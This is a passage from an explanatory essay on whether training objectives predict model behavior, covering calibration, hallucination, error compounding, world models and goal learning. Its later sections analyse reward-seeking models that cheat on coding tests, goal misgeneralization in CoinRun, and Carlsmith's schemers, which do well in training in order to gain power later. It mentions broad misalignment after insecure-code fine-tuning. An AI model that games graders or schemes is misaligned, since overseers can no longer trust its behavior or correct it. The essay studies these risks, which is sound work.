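A more general way to measure a pretrained model's bias is to see how it extrapolates from very little new data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. For the board game Othello, it works like this:

1. Take networks that have learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. Different lists can lead to the same board.
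2. Assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each board.
3. Fine-tune a network on a small sample of move lists with these labels, and record its predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat with many random labelings. A network that extrapolates from the board should give the same prediction for two lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different predictions for lists that lead to different boards.

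On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board. The untrained networks began fine-tuning with random parameters.

| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.563 | 0.610 |
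| Mamba, untrained | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.682 | 0.728 |

All the pretrained networks chose a legal move about 90% of the time or more. Yet pretraining did not make the Transformer better at treating equal boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. In a simpler task, where a network tracks a position on a line of five squares, every network always chose a legal move, but their biases again differed. The LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the two measures, while the Transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677.

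Vafa and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using instead of the board. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks treated such boards more alike than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

This result is less damaging to teleological analysis than it first appears. Minimizing the loss requires good probabilities for the next move at each step, and the legal moves matter more for this than the exact position of every piece. A careful argument from the objective would have predicted that networks learn the legal moves, but it would not have supported the stronger claim that a good predictor must rely on the whole board whenever it learns something new.

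In the best-known part of the work, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict orbits, using 10 million simulated sequences. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The Transformer's predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law.

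The odd formulas should be interpreted cautiously. The search program returns its best formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the Transformer may not have been using any of them. Also, a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbits may have given the Transformer too little information about the masses, while the comparison model received them directly. The separate probe results also showed a weak bias toward the Newtonian state, but they partly share this problem.

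The Othello measurements have better support, because the researchers measured the bias on one set of tasks and checked it on another. Networks with better probe scores also did better when fine-tuned on three new tasks, such as judging whether black or white had more pieces. However, these tasks depended on the board, as the probe did, and the comparison covered only a few architectures.

### Can a bias chosen afterwards explain anything?

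Psychologists had much the same dispute over Bayesian models of the mind. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modelers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the assumed goals until a model fits whatever people do, so almost any behavior can count as optimal. They also argued that simpler, non-Bayesian theories often fit the same data equally well.

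Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same year, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*. They distinguished the Bayesian framework from the models researchers build within it. No single experiment can refute the framework, but the same is true of other frameworks, and scientists judge them by how many good ideas they produce. A model with a definite prior makes predictions that can fail. Griffiths and his colleagues also denied that most Bayesian modelers claim people are optimal. Bowers and Davis answered that many modelers write as if they do claim this.

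"Networks prefer simple solutions" is a framework. If Raventós and colleagues' networks had kept memorizing, someone could have said that looking up a stored task is simpler than solving a regression problem. The framework becomes a testable model only when researchers specify how they will measure simplicity and how strongly it counts against a lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues specified both, so their predictions could have been shown wrong in three of their setups.

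Researchers who study networks can also do what psychologists can't. They can sample thousands of untrained networks to estimate a prior, or retrain the same network from a different start. This makes it possible to fix the bias before looking at the behavior in question, although only some of the work above did so:

| Work | Source of the bias | Test on cases not used to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Thrampoulidis | Proof | Simulations on artificial data followed the theorem |
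| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Random networks | Upper limits on test error followed the error on new images |
| Raventós and colleagues | Comparison with two known predictors | None for the threshold, which they observed |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | File sizes and three fitted parameters | Held-out 20% of combinations, and the growth in switching time |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Efficiency and stability | None for the original result, which they set out to explain |
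| Vafa and colleagues | Probe with random labels | Three new Othello tasks |
| Das and colleagues | Varying the initial scale | None, since they measured the effect directly |

The successful forecasts all concern small networks on problems where researchers knew the possible solutions or the true state. Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers what they expected fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code to do. These experts knew the kind of data and training and had whatever intuitions about inductive bias their field could offer, but they did not foresee the broad misalignment.

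## Predictions about language models, tested one by one

Nobody had a firm argument about what fine-tuning on insecure code would do. Many better-known predictions about language models do come with an argument from next-token training. For each one, we can ask what it needs besides a low loss:

- It may hold for every model whose population loss is near the minimum.
- It may hold only if the model's remaining errors go in a particular direction.
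- It may hold only for certain training data.
- It may hold only if training has a particular inductive bias.

Some predictions need several of these conditions at once.

### What a small loss gap guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a gap in the loss into a limit on how wrong a model's probabilities can be:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The average of several numbers' square roots is never larger than the square root of the numbers' average, so Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages over contexts. If a model's population loss is 0.02 nats above the minimum, its average total variation distance from the true next-token probabilities is at most √0.01, or 0.1. Whatever set of tokens we pick in each context, the model's probability for that set is off by at most 10 percentage points on average.

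The guarantee weakens quickly for less common contexts, because the whole gap in the loss could come from them. For a kind of context that makes up a tenth of the training distribution, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.32. At one hundredth, it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so the inequality gives no useful limit for contexts this rare or rarer.

The limit also weakens as texts get longer, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit reaches 1 after 100 tokens. To keep the distribution of 500-token texts within 0.1 of the true one, the divergence would have to be at most 0.00004 nats per token. Nobody knows how large this divergence is for a real language model.

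The table gives the verdict on each prediction.

| Prediction | What it needs besides a low loss | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model's token probabilities match real frequencies on common text | Nothing | Follows from Pinsker's inequality |
| A pretrained model's confidence on quiz questions matches its accuracy | An inductive bias toward easy corrections | Good support before post-training, often false afterwards |
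| A pretrained model states falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern | Data in which many such facts occur only once, and calibration | A theorem under idealized assumptions; later training can reduce the problem |
| Errors compound until long answers are almost never right | A risk of fatal error that stays above a fixed level | Does not follow from the objective |
| A model that learned only from text cannot produce meaningful text | A theory of meaning | The loss does not settle it; a related prediction about behavior failed |
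| A model that predicts well must contain a model of the world | Suitable data and an inductive bias | Evidence in small cases, no guarantee |
| Mistakes are more common when the right answer is improbable text | Errors that lean toward common text | Still true of a reasoning model from 2024 |

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be right. A low loss guarantees this for next tokens on the training distribution. The average difference between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the average total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one, because grouping contexts by confidence can cancel errors but not increase them.

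Quiz questions are a tiny part of the training text, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give another reason to expect calibration on these questions. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment to it would lower the loss.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds improvements this easy. This is a modest assumption about inductive bias, because the model doesn't have to be near the minimum in any other respect. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though the forecasts aren't very useful.

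The correction is harder to learn when an answer takes several words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so to lower its confidence in both, a network must estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected pretrained models to be calibrated when they answer directly. They expected that calibration could break under reward-based training, which doesn't minimize cross-entropy, and under step-by-step reasoning, because the network usually can't predict its final answer before working it out.

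They tested this in over 650 experiments on trivia and math questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned step by step about math, they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than that accuracy rate.

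Post-training usually has the opposite effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To measure calibration error, the paper sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The figures after post-training are for models in the usual chat format.

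| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before (points) | Calibration error after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

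Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. Most of the calibration loss remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so training was the main cause. The format also biased the models toward their own answers. They were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

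How post-training affects calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that fine-tuning with cross-entropy left it better calibrated than training on people's preferences between answers. This fits their theory, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

Even before post-training, a model's token probabilities are calibrated, but the confidence it states in writing is not. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six pretrained models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 17 and 52 points.

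### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model will produce them at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which follow no pattern a model could learn.

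The argument uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that consists of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the facts in a corpus occur once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind won't be in the corpus. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for statements it has not seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

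The exact statement is that, with probability at least 1 − r,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/r − √(6 ln(6/r)/n).

Here M is the share of the n training documents whose fact occurs only once, and plausible falsehoods outnumber facts by at least e^s to 1. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and replace each statement's true probability with its group's average. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the model's own. They also assume that each document contains at most one fact and that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true.

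Suppose M is 20%, miscalibration is 2%, the training set has a million documents, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms of the formula then subtract less than one percentage point, so with 99% probability, at least 17% of the model's statements are false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to classify statements as valid or not, on a test in which half the examples are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. Any language model can act as a classifier if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The argument then runs as follows:

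1. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of valid examples below the threshold plus the share of errors above it.
2. Every error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/E. The share of errors above it is therefore no larger than the total probability that the model gives them.
3. Let δ be the difference between the model and the training distribution in how much probability each puts above the threshold. The share of valid examples below it is then at most the model's total probability below it, plus δ.
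4. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest of the model's probability down there belongs to errors.

Adding these up gives

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ.

If valid statements are hard to recognize, they are hard to generate reliably. δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the absolute rate at which the loss changes as one starts to rescale all the probabilities above the threshold. Cross-entropy training should therefore make δ small, as long as the network can learn such a simple rescaling.

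They also extend the result on arbitrary facts to questions, and allow "I don't know" as a valid answer. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

S is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs only once with a real answer, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, W is 364. If S is 20% and δ is 1%, the lower bound on the error rate is 17% with 100 million examples but less than 7% with one million, so it is weak for small collections of facts. A calibrated model can provably get its error rate down to about S, so the bound cannot be raised much.

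The exact population minimizer would never hallucinate in this setting, because it matches the training distribution, which gives every falsehood zero probability. The bounds apply to models that learn from a finite sample, so they depend on the data as well as the objective. A small loss gap per token also doesn't rule out a high rate of falsehoods. If a model puts 20% of its probability on falsehoods and spreads the rest over true statements in the right proportions, its loss is 0.22 nats per statement above the minimum, or 0.011 nats per token for statements of 20 tokens.

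Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact occurred. They trained word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that occurred once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate rose only half as fast as the share partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also increased. They then fine-tuned Transformers on short biographies and deliberately made some of the models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of eight setups. The strength of the relationship varied between models, so they treat the bound as a guide to direction rather than a formula for the rate.

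The theorem doesn't cover every false statement. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent references, since most publications appear many times on the web. Language models have made both kinds of error, so these errors must have other causes, such as limited capacity.

A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on how developers grade models. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score. If a right answer added one point and a wrong one subtracted nine, guessing would raise the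 expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers improve what they measure, and that most of them don't measure calibration.

### Whether errors compound

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, used next-token generation to argue that language models are "doomed". Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

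(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as reported in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

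The training objective doesn't imply this decay. Sampling from the population minimizer produces each text exactly as often as it occurs in the training distribution, however long the text is. Kalai and colleagues remark that, from a statistical point of view, generating one token at a time is no more significant than people speaking one word at a time. LeCun's argument must therefore be about models that fall short of the minimum, and it depends on how they fall short.

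We can write an exact version without assuming independence. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token ruins the answer beyond repair, e₂ the chance that the second does if the first did not, and so on. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_n).

The probability that an answer is entirely right falls to zero exponentially with length if the risk of error at each token, given no earlier errors, stays above some fixed level. It doesn't fall to zero if that risk shrinks fast enough as the text goes on. For example, if the risk is 1% divided by the square of the token's position (1% at the first token, 0.25% at the second, 0.11% at the third), an answer of any length has at least a 98% chance of being entirely right. The training objective doesn't determine which case applies.

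Errors in real models are not independent. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they generated the whole number, but did better when the prompt supplied the correct earlier digits. One explanation is that a wrong digit in the context makes later digits more likely to be wrong.

This supports LeCun less than it seems to, because clustered errors make his formula too pessimistic if we put an average error rate into it. For example, if 5% of 500-token answers go wrong and a fifth of the tokens in those answers are errors, the average error rate is 1%, but 95% of the answers are completely right.

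The formula also assumes that no error can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that this assumption holds for systems that check their own output. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens and later corrects 99% of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors is 0.01%, and 95% of 500-token answers are right. But correction at a constant rate only postpones the decay, and at 50,000 tokens the share of right answers is back to 0.7%.

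Kalai and colleagues give an example in which a longer output is more reliable. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for only the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word and checks each letter before answering, reliably gets the right answer, 1. If every extra token carried the same risk, the longer output would have been less reliable. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, so the error rate depends on what the tokens are used for.

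Current AI agents often complete tasks that take far more than 500 tokens. This rules out a constant fatal error rate of 1% per token, but not every constant rate. A model with a rate of 0.0007% would still be right half the time after 100,000 tokens, and halving the rate would double that length. To test whether success falls exponentially, researchers would have to measure how one model's success rate changes as similar tasks get longer, and check whether a formula that allows for recoverable errors fits the results better.

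Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose such an alternative. They argue that only some tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, carry a serious risk:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and the error rate for the other tokens approaches zero as the context grows. One cited measurement found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. In a 500-token answer, that would be 45 key tokens. If the error rate is 1% for those and zero for the rest, the answer is right 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if every token has a 1% error rate.

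But if key tokens stay at 9% of the total, their number grows in proportion to length and accuracy still decays exponentially. At 5,000 tokens, only 1% of answers would be right. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length, n, or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all these quantities on one benchmark.

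Critics of the compounding-error argument also cite the success of majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. This raised accuracy on a set of math problems by 17.9 percentage points. It is weak evidence against compounding errors, because voting can also work when each attempt's chance of being correct falls exponentially with its length. If 30% of attempts are right and the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer still wins the vote.

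### Form, meaning and models of the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical prediction in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn meaning. They argued that text is only form, while meaning connects that form to something outside language. Their best-known example is a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded people. It learns the statistical patterns of their messages, cuts the cable and replies to each person in the other's place. But it has never seen the things they write about, such as coconuts, and doesn't know that the signals refer to anything.

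Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to give itself away when someone asked for help with something new, such as building a catapult out of coconuts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that current language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The argument has therefore done badly as a prediction about behavior. Its mistake is to infer a network's abilities from the kind of data it was trained on. What people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like, so a network that predicts the text well can learn a good deal about them.

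The claim about meaning is harder to refute, since even perfect replies might be meaningless. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore use a strengthened version of the story in which the two people never notice the switch. They answer with a theory of representation. On this theory, an internal state refers to something in the world if a learning process selected that state because it tracks the thing, and if the state then helps to produce the output. They see two ways for language models to meet this condition:

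- Developers may fine-tune a model for factual accuracy, which favors internal states that track facts.
- Pretraining alone may select such states in limited domains, where tracking the world is a good way to predict the text.

This will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Bender and Koller also stressed, that meaning requires an intention to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave that question aside and do not claim that the models understand anything. Measuring the loss would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what meaning requires.

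Others have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same objective. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in interviews in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. In his example, a model predicting the criminal's name at the end of a detective novel would have to follow the plot and weigh the clues. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, the author could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, but a perfect predictor would have to factor each product.

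Both examples are correct about the minimizer's outputs, provided that the correct continuation follows from the context. They don't show that training will produce that minimizer, and Yudkowsky himself did not expect a GPT model to factor large numbers. The reduction in loss may also be tiny. If a novel has ten equally likely suspects, solving the crime lowers the loss by at most 2.3 nats on a single token. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.000023 nats per token. A model could be within 0.02 nats per token of the minimum and still do no better than guess the culprit in every detective novel.

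Even when the argument predicts behavior well, it doesn't determine what is inside the network. The best-known evidence that training can produce an internal model of the world comes from the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the board. The network mostly predicted legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares.

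A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal representation of the board, and its predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the altered board.

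Sutskever and Yudkowsky's argument therefore suggests the right conclusion for this network, in a domain where every legal move depends on the board. That result needed suitable data and a training process that favored this solution. It doesn't mean a network will rely on the board for everything. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, the networks that learned new Othello tasks relied more on which moves were legal than on the full board.

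Millière and Buckner call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to treat a description of the training task as an explanation of what the trained system does. A language model does "just predict the next token", and it also just multiplies matrices, but neither statement identifies the mechanism that produces a particular answer. In *LLMs Are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski similarly compare the next-token description to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which describes organisms in terms of the success of their genes. They argue that both leave out important explanations at other levels.

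This reply counters Bender and Koller's inference, because a network trained to predict text may do so by tracking things in the world. It equally counters the claim that good prediction guarantees a world model, because a network may predict well by some other means. It applies less to McCoy and colleagues, who made no claim about the mechanism behind their cipher results.

### Improbable answers in newer models

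In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable text. Training for reasoning therefore weakened the effect without removing it. This 2024 result doesn't establish how large the effect is in 2026 models.

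## Predicting a model's goals from its reward

Reasoning models such as o1 learn partly from reward, a number that a grader assigns to their output. Given this training, some people expect the model to seek reward itself, while others expect it to acquire the goal its designers rewarded, such as writing code that works. A goal here is whatever a system's behavior steers toward in a range of circumstances, including ones that never came up in training.

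### What reward does to a network

In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the network acts, the grader gives a reward, and the parameters change by

step size × reward × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s. Suppose a robot has a single parameter z and picks up trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−z). At z = 0, that is 50%. If it picks up the trash, gets a reward of 10 and has a step size of 0.1, z rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The 10 scales the update, but the network never receives it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it.

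Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built an argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. His example is an AI that puts trash away while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. The AI may later work out what the button does and consider pressing it, but training has not strengthened any computations about buttons. Pressing it would also turn the AI into one that no longer cares about trash, so an AI that cares about trash has a reason not to press it.

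Training favors systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show it will produce systems that aim at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded object is also the only red one, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Turner adds that theorems about learning the policy with the highest reward rely on conditions that real systems don't meet, such as enough exploration to discover every rewarding option.

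Turner later specified that the essay is about policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. For example, some programs are designed to search possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward.

For policy-gradient methods, the argument shows that a model trained on reward doesn't necessarily seek reward, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. How likely it is depends on which computations are already in the network for training to strengthen. Turner wrote that he had not yet analyzed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards and graders.

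### Why broad training might favor reward-seeking

The best reply to Turner starts from a possibility he raises himself, that training on many kinds of task could favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If a model learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and put away trash, this habit helps with all three tasks, while a habit specific to trash helps with only one. With a thousand equally common kinds of task, training could strengthen the general habit a thousand times as often as any specific one. Turner answers that this training selects just as strongly for models that simply do each of the rewarded activities.

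A model whose only goal is working code and a reward-seeker no longer earn the same reward if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that on 5% of coding tasks, a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The first model gets no reward on these tasks, while the reward-seeker gets full reward, so the reward-seeker's average is higher by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a model with a learned habit of cheating on that kind of test would get the same reward as the reward-seeker without having reward as a goal.

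Broad training with an imperfect grader is a reason to take reward-seeking seriously, but predicting it still requires assuming that training is more likely to produce one general goal than a collection of specific habits.

### The coin at the end of the level

The other inference, from the rewarded goal to the learned goal, has a clear counterexample. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, enough variety for them to play unfamiliar levels well.

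The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They found similar results in three other games:

| Game | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with objects | A yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
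| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

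Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin's usual position. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those estimates. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, and neither proxy was the coin.

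To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared how well two kinds of explanation fit an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it follows fixed responses to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, they put the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal at 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position and at 0.07 for a mostly random path.

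### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues then randomized the coin's position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomization helped further.

If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the randomized levels, it loses an average of 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or 0.09 of the 10 points available per level. That small loss was enough for agents to learn to pursue the coin. In the maze, however, agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide even when its location varied within a small region, and stopped only when the region was quite large. A small difference in reward therefore doesn't guarantee that agents learn the intended goal.

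Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and varied the coin's position differently. Agents trained only with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins in the other 80%. The reward didn't determine this behavior, because "get coins, but only near the right-hand end" would have earned just as much in training. The training process must have favored the simpler rule.

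Predicting an agent's goal requires knowing both its training levels and its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. This fits the agents that learned to go right and those that learned to collect keys, which they needed to open chests. It's harder to see how anyone could have used it to predict that the maze agents would choose objects by color over shape.

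### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "schemer" for a model that performs well in training to help itself or other AIs gain power later. He estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would be a schemer if it was somewhat better than human-level, had coherent goals, understood its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

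One argument for taking scheming seriously is the counting argument:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because high reward now will help it pursue that goal later.
3. More of the possible models with high reward are therefore schemers.
4. Unless something favors the others, training will probably produce a schemer.

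Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version. He argues only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and that we should therefore give the possibility substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), pointing out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers elsewhere, so someone counting functions would predict failure, but the network generalized. Networks can also represent the functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but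 scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities we list are that an event happens and that it doesn't, every event is 50% likely.

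Suppose a thousand schemer goals and one harmless goal all get high reward. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the probability of a schemer is 99.9%. If each schemer goal is only a millionth as likely as the harmless one, the probability is 0.1%. The count is the same in both cases, so the probability also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives a general form of counting arguments that includes the condition "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Whether such a reason exists depends on the inductive bias of training.

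### Replies to the objection

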